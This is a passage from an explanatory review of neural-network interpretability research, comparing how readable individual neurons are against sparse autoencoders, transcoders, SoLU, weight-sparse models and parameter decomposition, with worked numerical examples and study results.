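Another choice is what to treat as one job. A neuron might fire on both the English idiom "kick the bucket" and its French equivalent, "casser sa pipe". Cammarata mentions related idioms in two languages as a case where the count depends on whether the auditor lumps them together. The cat and car neuron, the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, raises the same problem. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes Cammarata's new reading of it as a detector of sharp V shapes that spread outwards, which would give it one job. Fox faces and rising flames also activate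 it, while rounded shapes usually suppress it.

A lenient auditor could find one job almost anywhere. A simple control is to make fake poles by combining the top texts of two unrelated poles, and to see how many of these the auditor accepts. Suppose the auditor accepts every pole that really has one job and also accepts 30% of the fakes. If mixed poles pass as often as fakes do, an observed share of 90% means a true share t with

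t + 0.3(1 − t) = 0.9

which gives t = 0.86. If the auditor accepts 80% of the fakes, the true share is only 50%.

### How far down to count

The treatment of weak activations can change the count even more. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic, whose weak activations bring in other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose such a neuron fires 1,000 times in a sample of text: 50 times on the Titanic with an activation of 10, 250 times on other voyages with an activation of 3, and 700 times on machines of the period with an activation of 1. The share of its firing that concerns the Titanic depends on the rule:

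| Rule | Share about the Titanic |
|---|---|
| Count every firing equally | 5% |
| Weight each firing by its activation | 26% |
| Weight each firing by its squared activation | 63% |
| Count only activations above half the maximum | 100% |

Percentiles are a common way to set the cut-off, but they work badly for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample of a million, the top 3% includes all 1,000 firings and 29,000 tokens on which the neuron is practically silent. For a neuron that fires on half of all tokens, the same rule would leave out most of its activity.

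Cammarata opposes a single standard for all neurons and believes researchers should respect the activation range and sparsity that each neuron learned. This is reasonable for studying one neuron, but it makes a count across many neurons hard to reproduce. He also reports that weak activations mostly add related things, so including them broadens a neuron without making it incoherent. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations, though he notes that these samples were relatively small.

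*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how much the cut-off matters. A transcoder is a second network that imitates an MLP layer using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder units with the neurons of Gemma 3 4B, treating each pole of a neuron as a separate unit. They scored each unit by how easily an automated judge could distinguish the texts that activated it. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units when the texts came only from the top activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole activation range. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that individual neurons are polysemantic over this wider range, although the weaker activations form several coherent groups.

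Their test can't be used to fully distinguish this from Cammarata's view. A neuron that fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about steam engines would also score lower, because the texts that activate it weakly are harder to tell apart from those that activate other neurons responding to transport or machinery.

Cammarata doesn't think the 90% figure itself matters much. He had taken it out of a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without even a rough number. He thinks the more important question is why different things share a neuron, which he explains mostly by recursive generalisation.

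### One dominant role in most neurons

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the companion paper on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains many small groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how much of the neurons' activity the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, it would have risen to 2.058, and a token that the model had given a probability of 50% would then typically get about 47%.

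The result is useful mainly because it justifies ignoring weak activations. If the model works almost as well without them, a description of only the strong activations covers most of what a neuron contributes. The result doesn't directly measure how many jobs a neuron has. It also doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the neurons that stay on differ from token to token.

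Tigges and colleagues counted each neuron's jobs by grouping its firings according to which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons used the output. They call these groups modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more causally important than the others. Neurons with more than one important mode had only a few.

A neuron can have many more or fewer modes than triggers. Suppose a neuron fires 500 times on place names and 500 times on surnames, but its firings on surnames hardly affect the model's predictions. Reading the texts that make it fire would suggest two jobs of equal size, but measuring its effects would show one dominant mode. A neuron can also have one trigger and two modes, if later neurons use its output in two unrelated ways.

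### How well the descriptions predict firing

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, which the researchers then tested in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is easy to reject. For a neuron that fires on Colorado, for example, a judge could do well by picking out anything about the American West. Most neurons also fire rarely, so a judge with 95% accuracy can still produce far more false positives than true positives on ordinary text.

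DeepTech describes a harder test from Cammarata's essay, which used 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used the descriptions to write new texts that should activate each neuron, along with near misses, which were closely related texts that should not. Among the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of the near misses. With equal numbers of each, the accuracy would be 82.5%. This is still good evidence that the descriptions have predictive value, since a description that captured only the general topic would have produced similar rates for both kinds of text.

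Another detection test gave much lower scores for ordinary neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a model that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer during training. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons based on the texts that activated them most strongly, then used each description to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did. Its accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for an ordinary dense model with the same loss. The dense model's score was therefore about 0.61, when guessing would give 0.5. The gap between 0.61 and 0.95 could come from the models, the quality of the descriptions, or both. GPT-4o-mini only read a neuron's top texts, whereas Tigges and colleagues' agents could run experiments.

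The simulation test measures whether a description is good enough to stand in for the neuron. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then had a model simulate the neuron's activations token by token from its description. In text where the neuron fires strongly, the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The share of the total damage may be lower. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be recovered, a score of 73% would mean a recovery of 0.058, or 58% of the total.

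This is better evidence of the neuron's role than a correlation is, because errors count only if they affect the model's output. But it doesn't cover weak activations, where the researchers found that descriptions are less precise.

In the last test, input synthesis, a model wrote text to match the description. Some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the description must have captured something that drives the neuron, not just something the collected examples had in common. The description could still be incomplete. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on text about shipwrecks and 8 on text about tax law, a description that mentions only shipwrecks could pass this test with a record activation.

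### Larger models need more neurons per token

All of the paper's sparsity figures come from a single model. On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai published a replication with 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The researchers allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token.

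In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
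| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether this makes larger models "cleaner" depends on whether one cares about the share or the number. The number matters more for explaining a whole prediction. Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, reading them at one per second would take about 79 hours for a single token.

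Most explanations don't need to be that complete. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain subject-verb agreement, because they asked what makes the model prefer one verb form over another and left everything else at its average. Inneratom-ai studied what the model needs for its full predictions on ordinary text, which depend on grammar, topic, style and facts.

Two features of the method may inflate the number of neurons or its growth with model size. The method lets the loss rise by a fixed percentage, which is a stricter limit for larger models because their loss is usually lower. The same percentage allows a rise of 0.087 in a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 in one with a loss of 2. The method also ranks neurons by activation, which is partly arbitrary in gated neurons, because making the up vector larger and the outgoing vector smaller by the same factor changes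 the activation but not the neuron's output. A ranking that also used the length of the outgoing vector might need fewer neurons.

### The shared expert and the router

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token regardless of which experts the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched when they removed weak activations. In each layer, they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Counting the shared expert's 512 neurons, they kept 832 of 4,608, or about 18%.

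inneratom-ai also ranked the shared neurons together with the others. The model then needed about 12% of them to stay within the same loss. The correction is substantial, but 12% is still well below the 21.5% that the largest Gemma 3 model needed.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron would respond to any short verb, but the router sends its expert only "is" and "was". The neuron's strongest activations will then all fall on those two words, and it will look like a detector for them alone. To test for this, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens from two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting.

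Inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The result may not hold there, because that model's choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) used sparse probes and found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. The gap widened when the router used a smaller share of the experts. They take this as a sign that sparsity pushes neurons towards single meanings. But the router's sorting of inputs could produce the same pattern without any change in the neurons.

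The distinction may not matter much to someone describing one particular model, because the router is part of that model and a neuron that never receives other verbs can't respond to them. It matters a good deal for the general claim that neurons are readable, because a result that depends on the router wouldn't apply to dense models. Cammarata's finding that the two kinds of model look roughly similar is evidence against the router having a large effect, though his audit used a different measure from the one Herbst and colleagues used.

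### The choice of text

These figures all also depend on the text that researchers ran through the model. testingthewaters raised this in a post on 14 November 2026, four days after Tigges and colleagues' paper appeared. Researchers originally studied models from the inside partly to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, which is most likely on unusual text. The post proposes, as a minimum standard, that we should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

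An average over ordinary text can hide serious failures. Suppose that removing weak activations raises the loss by 1.9% on 99% of the text and doubles it on the remaining 1%. If the loss started out equal on both parts, the average rise is 0.99 × 1.9% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2.9%. This matches the reported figure, even though the model would perform much worse on the rare text.

Rare modes are also easy to miss. If a neuron has a second role in one of every 10,000 firings, tracing 1,000 firings will miss it about 90% of the time. To look for rare behaviour, testingthewaters suggests trying glitch tokens, odd strings such as "solidgoldmagikarp" that can make a model behave strangely.

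Input synthesis partly addresses the concern about unfamiliar text, because the agents wrote text that wasn't in the corpus. However, they wrote it to confirm a description. Finding surprises would require searching for text that makes the neuron fire when the description predicts it won't.

### Which counts conflict

The table compares what each group of researchers measured, including two measurements that aren't shares of readable neurons but often come up in the same argument:

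| Source | Model | Unit counted | Weak activations | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | triggers of a neuron | included, but top excerpts had a large influence | GPT-4 | 1.7% well described |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | main job of a pole | the share depends on the cut-off | his team, with AI agents | about 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | causal role | count little, because they have little effect | circuit tracing and clustering | most have one dominant mode |
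| Shone and Dunlap | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | output of one firing | strength changes the size of the output, not its content | J-lens readings | two unrelated concepts in about 1% of cases or fewer |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma 3 4B | triggers of a pole | tested with and without | automated sorting test | similar to transcoder units at the top, worse over the whole range |
| inneratom-ai | 23 open models | neurons needed per token | set to zero | rise in loss | 14,000 to 286,000 in Gemma 3 |

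The most quoted contrast, between 1.7% and 90%, compares results from different models, tools and standards, as DeepTech also points out, so the two figures don't directly conflict. Someone would have to run Cammarata's audit on GPT-2 XL, or the 2023 method on Qwen3-32B, to find out how much of the change comes from the models.

Shone and Dunlap's 1% is about outputs, so it doesn't conflict with the counts of triggers. The replication doesn't contradict the 90%, because it counts how many neurons a model uses, not how many meanings each has. But the replication conflicts with reading the 7.8% as the share of all active neurons that the model needs, and it shows that dense models need considerably more.

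The clearest disagreement is about weak activations. Cammarata holds that they mostly extend a neuron's main job to related things, while Shabalin and Piotrowski describe neurons as polysemantic once the sample includes weaker activations. Both claims are about triggers and treat the two poles separately, so the same judge could test them on the same neurons. The judge would need to see the weak activations before learning the neuron's main job, then decide whether they are related to it more often than texts from another neuron are.

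Researchers also disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models have cleaner neurons than dense ones. Cammarata sees little difference, while Herbst and colleagues found a consistent difference. Auditing both kinds of model with the same cut-offs would help resolve this. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

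## Choosing between neurons and other units of analysis

A researcher who can't interpret a model's neurons can look for other units in the same model, usually directions that combine many neurons, or train a new model whose units are easier to interpret. Neurons need no extra training and describe the model's arithmetic exactly, so an alternative has to be interpretable enough to justify the extra training and its errors.

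### How a sparse autoencoder works

The best-known alternative is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Researchers adopted it mainly because they believed that superposition had mixed several features into each neuron. An SAE is a second network with one hidden layer. It converts a model's activations x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use these equations:

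f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here W_e is the encoder, W_d is the decoder, and b_e and b_d are biases. Each entry of f is the activation of one learned feature. The matching column of W_d is that feature's direction, a vector of length 1 with one coordinate per neuron. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

over a large number of activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of feature activation and so pushes most features to zero, with λ setting the price. The original model stays fixed throughout, and the SAE gets no information about how the activations affect its output.

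Take the three dog neurons from before, with activations a, b and c. A dog facing left gives (2, 0, 0) and a car gives (1, 1, 1). An SAE could describe them with four features:

| Feature | Direction | Encoder | Dog facing left | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog facing left | (1, 0, 0) | ReLU(a − b − c) | 2 | 0 |
| dog facing right | (0, 1, 0) | ReLU(b − a − c) | 0 | 0 |
| dog facing forward | (0, 0, 1) | ReLU(c − a − b) | 0 | 0 |
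| car | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | ReLU(1.73(a + b + c − 2)) | 0 | 1.73 |

Both reconstructions are exact, apart from rounding. The L1 penalty for the car is 1.73λ, but it would be 3λ if the car were rebuilt from the three dog features. Training therefore favours a separate car feature, even though the layer has only three neurons.

A transcoder has almost the same equations as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only describes the result, and this makes it easier to trace how earlier features produce later ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of several later layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that cross-layer transcoders don't fully explain attention, and that the weights between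 their features are so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately.

### Features and neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken's team at Anthropic tested SAEs on a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

One feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. No single neuron is nearly as specific to Arabic script. The neuron whose activations best match the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction is spread across many neurons, with 27 of them having weights of at least 0.1.

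The researchers chose that feature because it was easy to check. To see how readable a typical feature was, one of them rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, using this rubric:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0 to 3 |
| Fit with the tokens that activate the unit strongly | 0 to 5 |
| Fit with the tokens the unit promotes | 0 to 3 |
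| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether the effects on them differ clearly in size from the rest | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0 to 3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for promoted tokens can't earn the extra point. The rater scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, using examples from the whole range of activations, not just the top. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the rater couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron.

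Cammarata contrasts this result, 0 out of 14, with his estimate of 90%. The gap is too large for generous rating to explain, but it comes from one person and one very small model. That model's neurons would also be expected to be the most mixed, because it has only 512 of them to cover code, web pages and many languages.

Another problem is that a high description score alone doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the result. When Claude described the features and predicted their activations from the descriptions, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, such as "span", which made them trivial to describe. The real model scored higher only when the researchers tested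 the features' effects. Claude could tell which tokens a feature promoted with a median accuracy of 74% in the real model and 50%, the same as guessing, in the shuffled one.

### What a dictionary gets wrong

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, partly because training penalizes feature activations. If the car feature has activation f, the loss on a car is (1.73 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1.73 − λ/2. The penalty λf makes every feature's activation a little too low, even when the SAE has learned exactly the right directions.

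Replacing the real activations with the 4,096-feature SAE's output preserved 79% of the MLP layer's reduction in loss. If removing the layer raised the loss by 0.5, using the reconstruction would raise it by about 0.1. The largest SAE preserved 94.5%. Both figures overstate how well the method works, because a model without its only MLP layer is a very poor baseline. Bricken's team got similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer.

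When Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features, they followed the usual practice of letting an SAE's error term, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, count as a component of a circuit. An SAE circuit can therefore look small even though one of its components is a vector that nobody can interpret.

They also list splitting and absorption as faults of learned features. In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken's team suspect that the model distinguishes many of these contexts, and that a small dictionary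 gives a usable summary of them. If so, the number of features in a dictionary is weak evidence of how many the model has.

Absorption is more troublesome, because it leaves holes in features that look fine. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog, so that a cat gives (1, 0) and a dog gives (1, 1). There are at least two dictionaries that rebuild both exactly:

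| Dictionary | Penalty for a cat | Penalty for a dog |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" (1, 0) and "dog" (0, 1) | λ | 2λ |
| "animal" (1, 0) and "dog" (0.71, 0.71) | λ | 1.41λ |

Training favors the second dictionary because it needs fewer active features to represent a dog. Its dog feature has absorbed the animal direction, so its "animal" feature fires on cats but not on dogs. Someone who read only the "animal" feature's top examples would mistake it for a feature that fires on all animals.

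Dictionaries can also differ from one training run to the next. If ten features are equally common and useful, and a dictionary has room for five, there are 252 equally good choices, and the random start may decide between them. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues avoided SAEs partly because the results depend heavily on training settings. However, when Bricken's team trained a second transformer from a different random start and gave it its own SAE, they found a close match for the Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91. This was one of a few features they had selected for close study. An obvious precaution is to train at least two dictionaries and trust only the features that appear in both.

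Another criticism from Colin and colleagues is that SAEs can learn directions with negative coordinates, although a ReLU layer never produces negative activations. For example, the Arabic feature's three largest coordinates are all negative. Such directions can still make sense because the SAE subtracts a bias first, so a negative coordinate can mean that a neuron fires less than usual.

The resources needed to train an SAE grow quickly with the size of the model. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many features would have about 20 billion parameters for that layer alone. Researchers who want to follow a model through training also have to retrain or adapt the SAE as the model changes, whereas the neurons are already there at every step.

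### Asking people to compare

Whether a unit is readable depends partly on the people reading it, so Colin and colleagues ran experiments with 481 people recruited online. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each person saw only neurons or only directions from a dictionary, and the experiments covered 80 units in each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

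The dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, which approximates a table of activations A as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

with no negative numbers in Z or D. Each column of D is a direction, and Z records how much of each direction every image contains. Because nothing can cancel, the directions have to add up to the activations like parts of a whole.

In the first experiment, if a unit's top images were all fish and the contrasting images were all dogs, participants could pick the fish without noticing what the unit responded to. In the later experiments, the researchers matched the categories of the two groups as closely as they could, but they think this only partly solved the problem.

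| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary directions were easier to recognise than neurons in every comparison, and in both networks they became easier to recognise in deeper layers. ResNet50's dictionary directions were more readable than the other network's, but the two networks' neurons did not differ significantly. A ranking of models by how readable their neurons are may therefore not hold for other units.

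The comparison somewhat favored the dictionary. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This fairly tests whether a neuron's mixed top images contain a cleaner pattern, but as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that a dictionary for the whole layer would be equally readable. The test also used only top images. In other studies, top examples have looked coherent even for random directions, so a third group of participants who judged random directions would have been useful.

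*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of their activations, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the activations vary along them. If two neurons' activations on three images are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the first component is (0.71, 0.71) and captures all of the variation, while either neuron alone captures half. The most important components did better than the most important neurons on two measures of how completely they accounted for the network, and people in a user study found the components significantly more interpretable.

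Part of this result is true by definition, because the first k components always capture at least as much variance as any k neurons. A test based on variance could therefore hardly have favoured neurons. The more informative findings are that the components also strongly affected the network's output and that people could interpret them.

The result also doesn't depend on superposition, because a layer has no more principal components than neurons. If the components are more readable, changing the axes was enough to make them so. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that random rotations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer matched far fewer concepts than its neurons did, since a carefully chosen mixture of neurons can be more readable than the neurons themselves even when a random mixture is less readable.

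### SoLU and the features it hid

Instead of looking for better units in a finished model, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity so that features would line up with neurons. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each weighted sum by its share of the layer's exponentials:

SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ × e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Neurons in a layer thus compete. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns them into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In this example, a feature with its own neuron keeps about 95% of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons keeps 25%.

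SoLU made neurons much easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored their performance. The researchers then spent one or two minutes on each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which kind of model a neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

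Normalisation can undo the competition. SoLU turns the weighted sums (4, 4, 0, 0) into (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Normalisation then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). Anyone who reads the activations before normalisation, as the researchers did, would dismiss the 0.37s as noise, even though they have the same effect on the next step as the 1.96s.

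The trained models seemed to exploit this. One neuron responded to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. A researcher sorted about a thousand of its examples and found many more unrelated ones among the weak activations after normalisation than before it. The check was informal, covered only one neuron, and was done by someone who knew which examples were which. Still, the result fits the recovery in performance. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU made some features easier to read by hiding others, which may now be harder to find than in an ordinary model. They later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron whose strong activations are coherent may still respond to unrelated things when it activates weakly.

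Bricken's team trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose there are four equally common features, each followed by its own token, and one neuron that is either on or off.

- If it fires only on feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
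- If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

A neuron that represents several features can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than one that represents a single feature. Language models are trained on this loss, so one team of researchers stopped trying to make neurons fully monosemantic through sparse activations and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

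### Models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with sparse weights on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each neuron has only a few connections, the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, and a person can read each neuron's connections.

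To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it when every other component was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

The quotation-mark circuit uses two neurons. One fires on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The two neurons and the attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

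Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to choose the wrong number. It did, and very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is, because nobody had designed the task to produce that failure.

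Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and the researchers have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a model of a given size, more sparsity means smaller circuits but worse predictions. Some concepts are still spread over several components that also do other jobs. The researchers don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. They have begun to train sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between the two, so that they can carry a change to a readable component of the sparse model over to the dense one. In an early test, changing the sparse model's quotation-mark signal made the dense model much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark.

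Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in weight-sparse models have a function that can be described on ordinary text, not just within a chosen task. They removed one weight at a time, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to recognise those places. A weight passed if, on new text, restoring it only where the program applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. In the strictest version of the test, 15% of nonzero weights passed in one of Gao's models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training clearly helps, though most of the nonzero weights in sparse models still have no reliable description. Many of these weights barely affect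 the predictions, but even among the sparse models' high-impact weights, only about a quarter passed.

### Splitting the parameters

Parameter decomposition writes the weights of an ordinary dense model as a sum, W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …, and searches for components such that only a few matter on any one input. On a sentence about French, for example, the model should behave the same if a researcher removes every component except those for French and for whatever else the sentence requires. An SAE breaks down a layer's output, whereas parameter decomposition tries to break down the weights that produced it, and a component may span several neurons. Methods from 2025 include attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. VPD, which Linsefors cites against superposition in neurons, follows the same idea. Parameter decomposition raises the same concern as SAEs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim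 note that the components may reflect the decomposition's training objective instead of the model's own computation.

### Which unit for which purpose

Neurons are a good place to start when explaining one known behaviour in an existing model. They need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and for subject-verb agreement they gave circuits about as small as SAE features did. If the important neurons turn out to be unreadable, researchers can try an SAE or transcoder already published for the model and check how much of the effect passes through its error term. Training a new one for a single behaviour is rarely worth it. When nobody knows how a model might do a task, a small weight-sparse model can be useful because it can suggest a mechanism to test in the larger model, as with the brackets.

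A dictionary is most likely to be worth the effort when researchers are searching for an unknown behaviour. They have no labelled examples to train a classifier on, and a feature like the one for Arabic script may be practically invisible in any single neuron. Because of absorption and missing features, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, so it makes sense to search the neurons as well. To find what finetuning changed, researchers should start with neurons, because the same neurons exist in the model before and after. Shone and Dunlap found hidden behaviours by comparing the two versions.

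For **monitoring**, the concept is known in advance and someone can usually collect examples, so the best default is a classifier trained on labelled activations. Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries, and in Shone and Dunlap's tests they usually beat selected neurons too. A single neuron or feature is a reasonable stopgap when labels are scarce, but relying on an absorbed feature is dangerous. A monitor built on the "animal" feature in the earlier example would never flag a dog.

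No current unit is satisfactory for **describing a whole model**. Neurons give an exact description, but a large dense model may need hundreds of thousands of them for a single token. Dictionaries give a more readable but incomplete description, and errors in one layer carry into the next. Weight-sparse models come closest to being fully readable, but they are tiny, and parameter decomposition is still at the research stage. For now, the most defensible approach is to keep neurons as the complete record, group them by what they do together, and report how much of the model's loss the groups account for.
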